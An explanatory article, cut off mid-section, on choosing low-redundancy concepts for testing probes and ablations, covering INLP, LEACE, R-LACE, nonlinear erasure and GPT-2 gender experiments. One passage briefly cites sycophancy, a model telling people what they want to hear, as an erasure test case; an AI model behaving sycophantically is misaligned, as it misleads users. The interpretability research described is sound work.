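# Choosing low-redundancy concepts as clean test cases for probing and ablation

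## What probes and ablations measure, and how redundancy misleads them

A probe reads information, such as whether a noun is singular, from a neural network's activations. An ablation removes something from the network so that researchers can see how the output changes. Researchers often combine the two by finding a concept with a probe, removing it, and checking whether the model can still do its task. The result is easy to interpret only if the model stores the concept once and separately from everything else, which it often doesn't. Researchers who want to test the methods themselves therefore have reason to look for a concept with few copies and few associations.

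### Activations, probes and erasure

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. At each position in the text it keeps one such list, called the activations. In GPT-J, an openly available model, the list has 4,096 entries. A language model is a stack of layers, and each part of a layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls anything that adds its output in this way a component. A component can be an attention head, which brings in information from earlier positions, an MLP layer, which works on one position at a time, or a single neuron inside an MLP layer. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

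A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which a concept's value may vary, for example with singular nouns towards one end and plural nouns towards the other. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activations. A linear probe has its own direction. It measures how far along that direction a point lies and predicts "plural" if the point is past some threshold.

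Concept erasure means editing the activations so that a given class of probes can no longer predict the concept. Linear guarding is the case where no linear classifier beats a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear guarding holds exactly when the activations have the same average for every value of the concept. A linear classifier can do no better on the real points than it would if every point moved to the average of its class. If those averages are equal, all the points move to the same place, and the classifier can only make a constant guess. Conversely, any difference between the averages lets some linear classifier beat a constant guess.

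"Better" here means lower expected loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, which is different from higher accuracy. For example, suppose a concept has two values and is read from a single number. Nine in ten examples of value A lie at −1 and the tenth at 9, while nine in ten examples of value B lie at 1 and the tenth at −9. Both averages are 0, so linear guarding holds, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the examples correctly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser, and that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept.

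Ablation replaces a component's output, or the part of that output along some direction, with zero, an average, or the value from another input. The choice of replacement matters because zero may be a value the component never takes in normal operation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally do not consider zero a principled choice, except for units whose default value is zero. Values from other inputs are more natural but noisy, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

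A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output by itself, usually to the score of the correct next token. Its total effect is how much the output changes when researchers ablate it and let later components respond. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect in their model. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also break later components that depend on it. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later components make up the remaining 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair.

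### The inference and its two failures

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the model's activations. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) has BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the right answer is "locks", not "lock". A probe reads the subject's grammatical number from the activations at the gap. The experimenters then edit those activations to remove the number or flip it to plural, and BERT fills the gap again. If it no longer rates "locks" as more likely than "lock", the natural conclusion is that it had been using the subject's number.

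Belrose and colleagues justify this by arguing that a model cannot depend on information its activations no longer carry, so if no probe can find the concept, the model can't use it either. This holds only if the probes are expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes may not meet this condition, since the layers after the edit are not linear.

The inference can go wrong in either direction. In a false negative, the experimenter removes one copy of the concept but another survives, so the behaviour stays the same and the experimenter concludes that the model never used the concept. In a false positive, the behaviour changes because the removal destroyed other information (collateral damage).

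Canby and colleagues measure both risks with a second set of probes, trained on separate data. Completeness is how fully the target concept has been removed, and selectivity is how well other properties have been preserved. Suppose that after an attempted removal, the second probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90%. With two possible values, full removal would mean 50%, and the completeness score is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doing nothing would give perfect selectivity but a completeness near zero, so the overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

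No method tested was reliable in every layer, and the two that remove a concept did worse throughout than the four that switch it to another value. The test covered only one task, with two properties of two values each, and it used a probe to judge the methods. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same three scores to a much larger model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

Four different troubles can produce these errors:

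- Correlation redundancy: several different directions each let a probe read the concept.
- Ablation redundancy: a linear probe can still read the concept whichever single direction researchers remove.
- Component redundancy: several components can produce the same effect on the output, so losing one changes little.
- Entanglement: the concept varies together with other information, so that reading or removing it also reads or removes that information.

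It is very easy to take correlation redundancy for ablation redundancy. A toy case with two numbers per example is enough to separate them.

### Two points in a plane

If every example of one class is at (1,1) and every example of the other is at (−1,−1), either coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly. The two directions are at right angles, and each carries the whole concept, so correlation redundancy is as high as it can be.

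Setting the first coordinate to zero moves the classes to (0,1) and (0,−1), and a probe on the second coordinate still makes no mistakes. An experimenter who trained a probe, found that it used the first coordinate, and deleted that coordinate would see no change. Subtracting each point's component along the direction (1,1) instead moves both classes to (0,0), so no probe can tell them apart. This example has no ablation redundancy, because deleting that one direction removes all the information about the class.

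The same holds in a thousand dimensions. If the classes sit at (1,…,1) and (−1,…,−1), any single coordinate still separates them after the other 999 are deleted, but removing the one diagonal direction that runs through both points makes the classes identical.

Training a probe does not favor the diagonal, because the first coordinate classifies these points exactly as well as the average of the two coordinates does. Removing a direction that classifies a concept well may therefore leave other probes able to read the concept.

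### Roger and Mennen on the word "redundancy"

The distinction comes from an exchange on the forum LessWrong. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Fabien Roger, 2023) examines Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that looks for a probe that separates true from false answers without using labels. Roger trained one such probe, then another at right angles to it, and continued until he had twenty. Average accuracy fell only slightly. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, removing the first probe's direction reduced accuracy from 92% to 91%. When he then removed a different direction, the line between the average activations of true and false statements, accuracy fell to about 50%, and probes trained with labels failed too.

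Twenty good probes may not indicate many copies of the concept, since they might all be sorting the statements in the same way. Roger also found that random, untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, and one of the method's inventors replied that many different planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space.

Roger concluded that the data had no "intrinsic redundancy", since a single direction held everything a linear probe could use. Alex Mennen objected in the comments with the example of a list in which every entry is the same quantity plus a little independent noise. Subtracting the average of the entries from each one, which ablates the (1,…,1) direction, removes the quantity even though the list holds many near-copies of it. Roger replied that they meant different things by "redundancy". He said the example had high correlation redundancy,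 whereas he had been arguing against the idea that redundancy makes it hopeless to look for one direction that holds all the information. That would require high ablation redundancy, which he had not found in the data.

Mennen argued that what Roger called ablation redundancy measures nonlinearity, not redundancy. Suppose some linear probe v reads the concept exactly, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Remove the direction Σv. Any linear reading w that survives is at right angles to Σv, so its covariance with v is zero and it has no linear information about the concept. If one exact linear probe exists, then deleting a single direction is enough to remove all linear information about the concept. In the two-point example, with equally common classes, every entry of Σ is 1. If v = (1,0), the probe that reads the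 first coordinate, then Σv = (1,1), so the direction to remove is the diagonal.

Mennen gives an example where one deletion is not enough. The coordinates x and y are independent and normally distributed, and the feature is x² + y². The best guess for the feature is 2 without knowing x, and x² + 1 once x is known. Deleting x leaves y, which is exactly as informative about the feature as x was, although y is the source of the other half of the sum rather than a copy of x.

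Roger granted that high ablation redundancy requires a nonlinear feature. He still used the word "redundant" because a dictionary defines it as "able to be omitted without loss of meaning or function", and he thought that definition fit well enough for a direction one can delete without hurting later probes.

Mennen seems right about the mathematics, and for concepts with two values, Belrose and colleagues' theorem goes further than he did. Removing the direction between the two class averages always makes the averages coincide, whatever shape the classes have, so strict ablation redundancy cannot occur for such a concept on the data in hand. Redundancy can appear only in looser forms: in accuracy when outliers shift the averages, on new data, or with nonlinear probes. Roger's drop to 50% therefore reveals less about language models than it seems to, and another commenter got the same drop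 from randomly generated points.

A concept with k values can require deleting up to k − 1 directions before its class averages coincide. If the averages of three classes form a triangle, deleting any one direction leaves at least two of them apart, and it takes a second deletion to bring all three together. Part of speech has many categories, so it can remain detectable after any single deletion even if the model has no redundant copy of it.

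### Spare components and tangled concepts

Finding the right direction does not help an experimenter who is ablating components, because two attention heads may both write the same concept along that direction. Erasing the direction after both heads have run removes both contributions, while ablating one head leaves the other's in place. Mueller borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so testing the throws one at a time leads to the conclusion that neither rock broke it.

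Philosophers call this overdetermination, and they distinguish it from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have had the same effect only if hers had missed. Self-repair resembles preemption. A backup head does little until researchers ablate the main one, so ablating heads one at a time reveals the main head but not the backup. Mueller gives examples of preemption in language models, but as of 2024 he knew of no confirmed case of full overdetermination in a large one. When several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect.

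Entanglement causes the opposite error. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider activations with two coordinates, one for a person's profession and one for gender. They prove that a gender probe trained to keep the classes as far apart as possible will also use the profession coordinate if profession correlates with gender among the examples nearest the probe's boundary, even though the gender coordinate alone predicts gender perfectly.

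Suppose the gender probe's direction leans 45 degrees toward the profession axis, so that it is (1,1) in (profession, gender) coordinates. Take two people of the same profession, at (1,3) and (1,−3). Deleting the probe's direction moves them to (−1,1) and (2,−2). A classifier that checks only whether the profession coordinate is positive gave both people the same profession before the deletion, but gives them different ones afterward. Its accuracy falls because the deletion mixed the two coordinates, even though the classifier had ignored gender. The usual inference from that drop would be that it had used gender.

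A better probe would avoid that mistake, but He and colleagues show that part of the problem remains even with perfect erasure. Suppose that gender is associated with which of two professions a person has, and that an eraser has made the average activations of men and women equal within each profession. The overall averages for men and women then differ by the gap between the two professions' averages, multiplied by the difference between the shares of women and men in one of the professions. Linear guarding of gender over the whole population requires that product to be zero. Because the shares differ, the professions' averages must be equal, which leaves a linear probe unable to read profession. An eraser that linearly guards gender over the whole population but keeps profession readable must therefore leave gender readable among people of the same profession. He and colleagues tested four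 image models on pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and found this leftover signal in all four after standard erasure. The mismatch between whole-population and within-group tests grew as the association between the attributes got stronger.

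## Gender in word vectors and biographies

Researchers often test new erasure methods on gender. In 2022, two groups each found a single direction in word vectors whose removal leaves linear classifiers no better than chance at predicting gender. A well-known earlier paper, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), three of whose authors belonged to one of those groups, had concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions. That would make gender a very redundant concept, and an experimenter who deleted one direction and saw no change would learn almost nothing.

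### Thirty-five rounds on word vectors

GloVe represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, called a vector, that is the same in every sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words and scored each by how far it lies along the line from "she" to "he". The 7,500 words furthest toward "he" became the male-biased class, the 7,500 furthest toward "she" became the female-biased class, and another 7,500 from near the middle became the neutral class. "Gender" here therefore means a word's position along that line. The direction from "she" to "he" separates the male-biased and female-biased classes perfectly because it was used to define them.

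Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), first trains a linear classifier to predict gender. The classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, is w. For a vector x, the product w·x measures how far x extends along w, and INLP replaces x with x − (w·x)w. The edited vectors have no component along w, so the classifier now assigns every word the same gender. INLP then trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no new classifier does better than guessing. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and for a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

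Before any editing, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance level. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%. This was expected, since INLP is meant to guard only against linear classifiers.

They also compared INLP with hand-picked directions from ten word pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "mother" and "father". A linear classifier could still predict gender with 80.7% accuracy after all ten directions were deleted, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. They took this to mean that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think to look for.

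The comparison shows that learned directions work better than hand-picked ones, but not that anyone needs ten of them, let alone hundreds. The number of rounds INLP takes is only an upper limit on how many directions one has to delete, because deleting fewer, better-chosen directions might have been enough.

### One direction is enough

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) chose a better direction to delete: the one from the average of the male-biased vectors to the average of the female-biased vectors. This single step, which they named mean projection, reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to get as low. When they added the neutral words as a third class, mean projection deleted two directions and reduced accuracy to 34%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. INLP took 12 rounds to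 do about the same.

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion by setting up a game. One player picks a direction to delete, trying to make the other player's classifier do as badly as possible. The other player trains the best linear classifier on what remains. Their algorithm for the game, R-LACE, found a single direction in GloVe whose removal brought accuracy to almost 50%, while accuracy was still above chance after INLP had deleted 20 dimensions. They also tried both methods on BERT activations, from which a linear classifier predicted a person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting INLP's first direction left accuracy at 99.0%, and deleting R-LACE's one direction left it at 52.5%. They say that this goes against the 2020 hypothesis.

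INLP's round count also varies a good deal between experiments. It was 14 for Haghighatkhah and colleagues, more than 20 in the GloVe test with R-LACE, and about 100 on BERT. One well-chosen direction was enough each time, so the count seems to depend more on INLP than on gender.

A classifier's own direction does so badly because it is not trained to point from one class average to the other. Let m be the vector between those averages. Deleting a direction w of length 1 turns this gap into m − (w·m)w, which is zero only if w points along m. A classifier makes the fewest mistakes by relying on coordinates where each class is tightly bunched, so training gives less weight to a noisy coordinate even if the averages lie much further apart there.

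For linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues show exactly how the direction to delete differs from the best regressor's direction. The direction to delete is the covariance between the activations and the label. The best regressor's direction is that covariance multiplied by the inverse of the activations' own covariance matrix, which generally changes the direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues give a similar account of support vector machines, the classifiers that INLP used on GloVe. A support vector machine maximizes the gap between the two classes, so only the points at the edge of the gap determine its direction. The rest of each class could be distributed quite differently behind the edge without changing that direction.

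### An example with numbers

Suppose two classes are equally common, and activations have two coordinates that are independent and normally distributed within each class. Class A has mean (1, 3) and class B has mean (−1, −3). Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 0.1 and the second a variance of 9, so their standard deviations are about 0.32 and 3.

The class averages are further apart on the second coordinate, but the first separates the classes far more reliably. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its average in class A divided by its variance, which gives 1/0.1 = 10 for the first and 3/9 = 1/3 for the second. The classifier's direction is therefore almost exactly along the first axis, and the classifier labels 99.95% of points correctly.

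Deleting that direction projects all points onto the line at right angles to it, which runs along (−1, 30), close to the second axis. On this line the class averages are at 2.97 and −2.97, with a standard deviation of 3.00 around each. A threshold at zero still classifies about 84% of the points correctly. The distance between the averages has fallen from 6.3 to 5.9, so most of the difference between the classes remains.

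Deleting the difference of means, (1, 3), puts the points on a line along (3, −1) instead. Class A's average on this line is 0, because 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0, and so is class B's. The two classes also have the same spread on the line, so they are identical and no classifier of any kind can beat chance.

INLP would need a second round here, which would delete the only remaining line and move every point to (0, 0). This would remove gender along with all other information in the plane, including the information along (3, −1), which had nothing to do with gender.

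Erasure does the same kind of damage to real word vectors, on a smaller scale. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked up the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after erasure. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP changed 43. INLP also appeared to improve the vectors, raising the correlation between their similarities and people's judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, compared with 0.385 after mean projection. This improvement came mostly from having fewer dimensions, rather than from removing subtler traces of gender. Following mean projection with 34 deletions of random directions raised the correlation to 0.478 on average, and random deletions alone raised it to 0.447.

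### The LEACE formula

Mean projection works because it gives the classes equal averages, which the theorem in *LEACE* requires for linear guarding. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can make the method less effective. Belrose and colleagues also state the equal-averages condition in terms of covariance. Let Z_j be 1 for examples of class j and 0 for all others. The covariance of an activation coordinate with Z_j equals the frequency of class j times the difference between the coordinate's average in that class and its overall average. These covariances are all zero exactly when every class has the overall average.

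Many edits meet this condition, including the useless one of setting every activation to zero. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the edit that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. They found that it is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is an activation vector and μ is the average over all examples. The matrix W whitens the activations, which means that it rescales them to have the same variance in every direction. P keeps only the part of the whitened x − μ that lies in directions related to the concept. Applying W to the covariances between activations and labels gives those directions. For a concept with two values, P keeps a single direction. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

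In the example above, the formula reduces to subtracting (1, 3) × (10x₁ + x₂/3)/11, which includes both directions compared earlier. LEACE uses the best classifier's weights, 10 and 1/3, to estimate how far a point lies toward class A. It then moves the point back by that amount along the difference of means, (1, 3). A point at (1, 3) gets an estimate of (10 + 1)/11 = 1 and moves to (0, 0).

LEACE and the first round of INLP move every point onto the same line, but in different directions. INLP moves each point perpendicular to the line, which leaves the class averages almost as far apart as before. LEACE moves each point parallel to (1, 3), which makes the averages equal. Mean projection also moves points parallel to (1, 3), but it uses (x₁ + 3x₂)/10 to estimate how far to move them, which gives more weight to the noisy second coordinate. The average squared distance moved is 18.1 for mean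 projection, 10.9 for LEACE, and only 1.3 for the INLP step, but the INLP step does not guard the concept.

### Erasing gender from biographies

A dataset of biographies gives a more independent test than GloVe, where the label "male-biased" comes from the vectors themselves. In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues collected about 400,000 short biographies from the web and labelled each with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. In the usual experiment, BERT turns each biography into one vector, researchers erase gender from the vectors, and a classifier then predicts profession from what remains. The erasure should reduce the classifier's accuracy as little as possible.

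It should also become fairer. The usual measure of fairness is the true-positive-rate gap. If a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses as nurses but only 70% of male nurses, its gap for nurses is 0.2. Researchers square the gaps for all professions, average the squares and take the square root.

*LEACE* reports that erasing gender by removing one direction lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy slightly to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the gain in fairness.

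This is consistent with the theorem, because LEACE equalises the average representations of men and women over the whole dataset, while the gap is measured between men and women within a profession. Gender can still be detected among people of the same profession, as He and colleagues' argument predicts, and a refitted classifier can use that signal again.

Ravfogel and colleagues had seen the problem in 2020 and changed INLP to deal with it. In each round they trained the gender classifier on one randomly chosen profession, such as nursing. On BERT they used 300 such classifiers. Profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095. Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced those 300 classifiers with one difference of means per profession, 28 in all. In their comparison, profession accuracy was 75.2% with this method and 74.7% with INLP, though INLP reduced the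 gap somewhat more. In a sense, then, gender needs more than one direction here, because each profession has its own pair of averages and the differences between them may not all point the same way.

The biographies also show that an imprecise erasure method can badly mislead someone who wants to know what a classifier uses. After R-LACE deleted one direction and the researchers refitted the classifier, profession accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to delete 100 directions to reduce gender information to a similar level, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%. An experimenter using only INLP would have concluded that gender contributes about seven percentage points to profession accuracy, when nearly all of that drop came from deleting other information.

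### What a nonlinear classifier can still read

Every result so far concerns linear classifiers, but nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender after linear erasure. On GloVe, a small neural network reached 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP's 35 rounds, so INLP's extra deletions did not remove more of the nonlinear signal. After R-LACE, two kinds of nonlinear classifier exceeded 90%.

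Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to remove this remainder with kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as if both had first been mapped into a much larger space, whose coordinates might be products of the original ones. A straight boundary in the larger space can be curved in the original. They therefore ran the R-LACE game in the larger space and trained a neural network to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors.

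The paper's introduction reports that a kernel classifier recovers gender with over 99% accuracy after purely linear erasure, but the highest figure in the detailed results is 98%, with 97% for a small neural network. Either way, linear erasure did little to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender.

Kernel erasure worked against the kernel it was built for but against little else. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings averaged 59% accuracy, while one with a polynomial kernel but different settings reached 98%. The small neural network scored 97% no matter which kernel the researchers had erased with. They had hoped to find one larger space that held all the information about gender, but they found no sign of it.

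Linear and nonlinear erasure had about the same effect on a test that compares how close men's and women's names lie to words for the sciences and the arts. The association score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel, including the linear one. Gender can therefore remain almost fully readable to a neural network even when one of its familiar effects on word similarity has halved.

More recent methods do protect against general nonlinear classifiers, though at first they also greatly reduced accuracy on profession. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which looks for a subspace where the whole distribution of vectors, not just the average, is the same for men and women, and deletes the rest. The better version runs LEACE first. Keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions brought a nonlinear classifier down to 55.9% on gender, but profession accuracy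 dropped from 80.0% to 65.5%. Two earlier nonlinear methods tested in the paper, FaRM and KRaM, reduced profession accuracy even more.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports much better results with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a vector and the other reconstructs it. The second network also receives the person's gender as an input, so the compressed vector doesn't have to encode gender, and a training penalty discourages it from doing so. The compressed vector must still encode everything else for the reconstruction to succeed. With accuracy on gender at about 56%, the compressed vectors still gave about 74% accuracy on profession. In the same comparison, an earlier method called Obliviator gave 56% on profession, or 61% when it used profession labels.

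| Erasure method, on BERT's vectors for the biographies | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
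| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.5% of the time in this dataset. Each paper trained its own classifiers, so a difference of a point or two between them means little, but the gap between 56% and 74% is too large to be explained by different classifiers. Evidently, much of the information that earlier nonlinear methods destroyed was not about gender.

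Simai and colleagues also prove that perfect reconstruction and a compressed vector that is statistically independent of gender would together remove gender completely and keep everything else. The proof relies on an assumption they call idealised, that gender is independent of everything else in the vector. This is false for the biographies, where some professions are mostly female and others mostly male. In their simulations, a small dependence did only a little harm.

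### Which kind of redundancy gender has

Each of INLP's later classifiers predicted gender from what the earlier ones had left behind, so gender in these vectors has plenty of correlation redundancy. The mistake in 2020 was to conclude that one must therefore delete many directions. The LEACE theorem already disproves this for the data used for fitting, and in the experiments a direction fitted on some words or biographies also worked on new ones.

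The nonlinear remainder could be a second copy of gender in another form, or it could be like the y in Mennen's x² + y², which is not a copy of x. High accuracy after linear erasure is consistent with both possibilities, and none of these experiments distinguishes between them.

Gender's entanglement with profession has the strongest support. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased gender from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Their method trains a nonlinear probe and nudges each activation to lower the probe's confidence, moving it only in directions in which similar, unedited activations already vary. The strongest version, which begins with LEACE and one other quick correction, brought a fresh nonlinear probe to chance on only 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by at most one point, and on 12 when it could fall by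 up to five. These counts are probably a little generous, because the researchers used test results to decide when to stop, and the probe was a small network with 7,200 training examples.

Avitan and colleagues ran the same test on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. The information to preserve was which answer a person prefers, and ordinary linear erasure was already enough, so not every concept has nonlinear leftovers. They attribute the difficulty with gender to its strong correlation with profession, and their tests on photographs of faces are consistent with this. They erased 40 facial attributes one at a time, allowing at most one point of damage to five other attributes. The method stayed within that limit for 39 of the 40 when the other five were the ones least correlated with the target, and for 19 when they were the most correlated.

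## Gender inside language models, and the proposal to test something narrower

Experiments on stored vectors measure what a classifier can still read after erasure, but not how a language model behaves when its activations are edited and the later layers run on the result. Fabien Roger tested this with GPT-2 and described the results on LessWrong on 3 November 2022. When he deleted a gender direction halfway through the network, the generated text hardly changed. One commenter suspected that gender was a poor test case because it has so many associations that a model may well store it many times over. The commenter thought a much narrower concept might give a clearer answer.

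### Deleting gender halfway through GPT-2

Roger used the version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, whose activations have 1,600 entries. He trained a linear classifier on the activations between layers 23 and 24 to tell sentences about men from sentences about women. It was right 95% of the time. He then moved every activation to the same median position along the classifier's direction, which amounts to one round of INLP. A new classifier still reached 90%. When he used RLACE to find the direction instead, accuracy fell to about 50%.

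The generated text followed the same pattern. Roger printed nine continuations from each version of the model, three for each of three prompts, using the same random seeds. Five of the nine were identical to the unedited model's after he deleted the classifier's direction, but only one was after he deleted RLACE's. In one continuation about a man called Ezra, the model now wrote "she". Deleting RLACE's direction also changed all three continuations about a herd of unicorns, so it affected more than gender.

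Roger at first mistakenly reported that the direction with the strong effect was one along which the two groups separate cleanly but only by a small distance. This puzzled him because GPT-2 seemed to make little use of the directions along which its activations vary most. He then realised that he had swapped the two directions. The classifier had found the clean separation, and RLACE had found the large difference. The correction resolved most of the puzzle, and he later accepted Haghighatkhah and colleagues' explanation that a classifier's direction need not point from one class average to the other.

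The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, so they were about 53 degrees apart. If RLACE's direction lies along the line between the averages, as linear guarding requires, then deleting the classifier's direction leaves √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of the distance between the averages, so 90% accuracy is not very surprising. Ravfogel, first author on the INLP and RLACE papers, wrote in the comments that the result had surprised his group too. They had started work on RLACE hoping to prove that INLP was optimal, but found that it isn't optimal for classification.

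### What the geometry leaves unexplained

The geometry explains the probe results better than it explains the model's text. Roger also scored how strongly GPT-2 favoured the pronoun that fits the sentence. A score of 0 means no preference, 1 is the maximum, and a negative score means the model favours the wrong pronoun. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested reversing the direction as well as deleting it. Reversing replaces an activation x with x − 2(x·d)d, where d is the direction scaled to length 1. Roger tried this and also tried doubling the direction.

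| Edit | Score with the classifier's direction | Score with RLACE's direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Delete | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Reverse | 0.68 | −0.29 |
| Double | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Reversing RLACE's direction made GPT-2 favour the wrong pronoun. This is good evidence that the direction carries gender information that the model uses, because damage alone would push the score towards zero, not past it. But deleting the same direction lowered the score by only 0.14, even though it reduced a linear probe to chance accuracy. If the pronoun had depended on this direction alone, the score should have dropped close to zero. Probably some other evidence of gender survived the deletion and was enough to determine the pronoun, but not enough to outweigh the reversed direction. That evidence could be a nonlinear trace of gender, or the name in the prompt if later layers can infer gender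 from it again.

Doubling RLACE's direction should have strengthened the preference for the right pronoun, but it slightly weakened that preference. Roger thought the edit had probably broken too many other things.

Nanda also asked whether the cause might be dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero and could lead a network to keep backup copies of information. Roger repeated the experiment on GPT-Neo-125M, a small model that he believed was trained without dropout. The results were similar, although this time deleting RLACE's direction harmed the model's writing on every subject.

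### Too many connotations

Nanda also suggested that gender is "fairly overdetermined" because the model represents several related things at once, such as being a woman, wearing a dress and having long hair. Deleting one of them may not matter much when the rest lead to the same answer.

Another commenter wrote that gender seems "unusually likely to have many connotations & thus redundant representations". They proposed testing information that a model infers but only ever uses for one binary query, so that a successful edit could change only one kind of thing. Their first example was whether a text is in British or American English, though they doubted it would work because that distinction probably has connotations too. Their second was whether a word form such as "lead" is a noun or a verb. Someone replied in the thread, agreeing that gender is the more useful example but not one that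 necessarily provides clarity.

There seems to be a trade-off between how much people care about a concept and how well it works for testing a method. People care about gender because models use it in so many ways, but those uses also make an ablation hard to interpret. Few people care whether a model can tell "lead" the metal from "lead" the verb, but that hardly matters for this purpose.

However, the step from "many connotations" to "redundant representations" needs more argument than it got. If "dress" and "long hair" each have their own direction, then several directions predict gender, which is correlation redundancy, and an experimenter has to find and remove all of them. If they share a direction with gender, the problem is entanglement, not redundancy. Deleting that one direction is enough to remove gender, but it also removes "dress" and "long hair".

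Roger tried one other concept, political left against political right, and got the same result as for gender. This shows that gender is not a special case, but it does not test the proposal, because politics has at least as many connotations as gender. A search found no later work that applies the same procedure to gender and an ambiguous word form on the same model, though some may exist.

It is also unclear what the comparison would prove if it used a classifier's direction. Suppose a model writes the noun-or-verb signal c, which is 1 for verbs and −1 for nouns, into a single coordinate. That coordinate also contains unrelated noise n, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A second coordinate contains only the same noise, so the activations are (c + n, n). The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to get exactly c, so its direction is (1, −1).

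Deleting that direction leaves only the sum of the two coordinates, c + 2n. If the noise is normally distributed, the sign of this sum still gives the right answer 84% of the time. Deleting the first coordinate instead leaves n, which can't distinguish nouns from verbs. An experimenter who trusted the classifier's direction might call the concept redundant, even though it has only one copy and no connotations.

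A narrow concept therefore does not protect against a badly chosen direction. It might help explain why GPT-2's behaviour changed so little even when Roger deleted a good one. If GPT-2 kept the right pronoun because a name, a dress and a stereotype all indicated the same gender, then deleting the direction for a concept without such connotations should change behaviour much more. If the change were just as small, connotations would be a poor explanation. Even "lead" is not a perfect candidate, because different words can follow a noun and a verb, so the model can use the distinction in more than one way.

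### One direction with many uses

Fabien Roger's own follow-up comes closest to comparing concepts, though it has no noun-or-verb test. He worked mainly with GPT-J and switched from testing what a probe can read to testing what the model uses. He ran the model on two sentences that differ only in gender, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". At some layer, he replaced the part of the "his" activations along a candidate direction with the corresponding part from the "her" sentence, and left the rest unchanged. If the direction holds all the gender information that the later layers use, the model should now make the same prediction as it does for "her".

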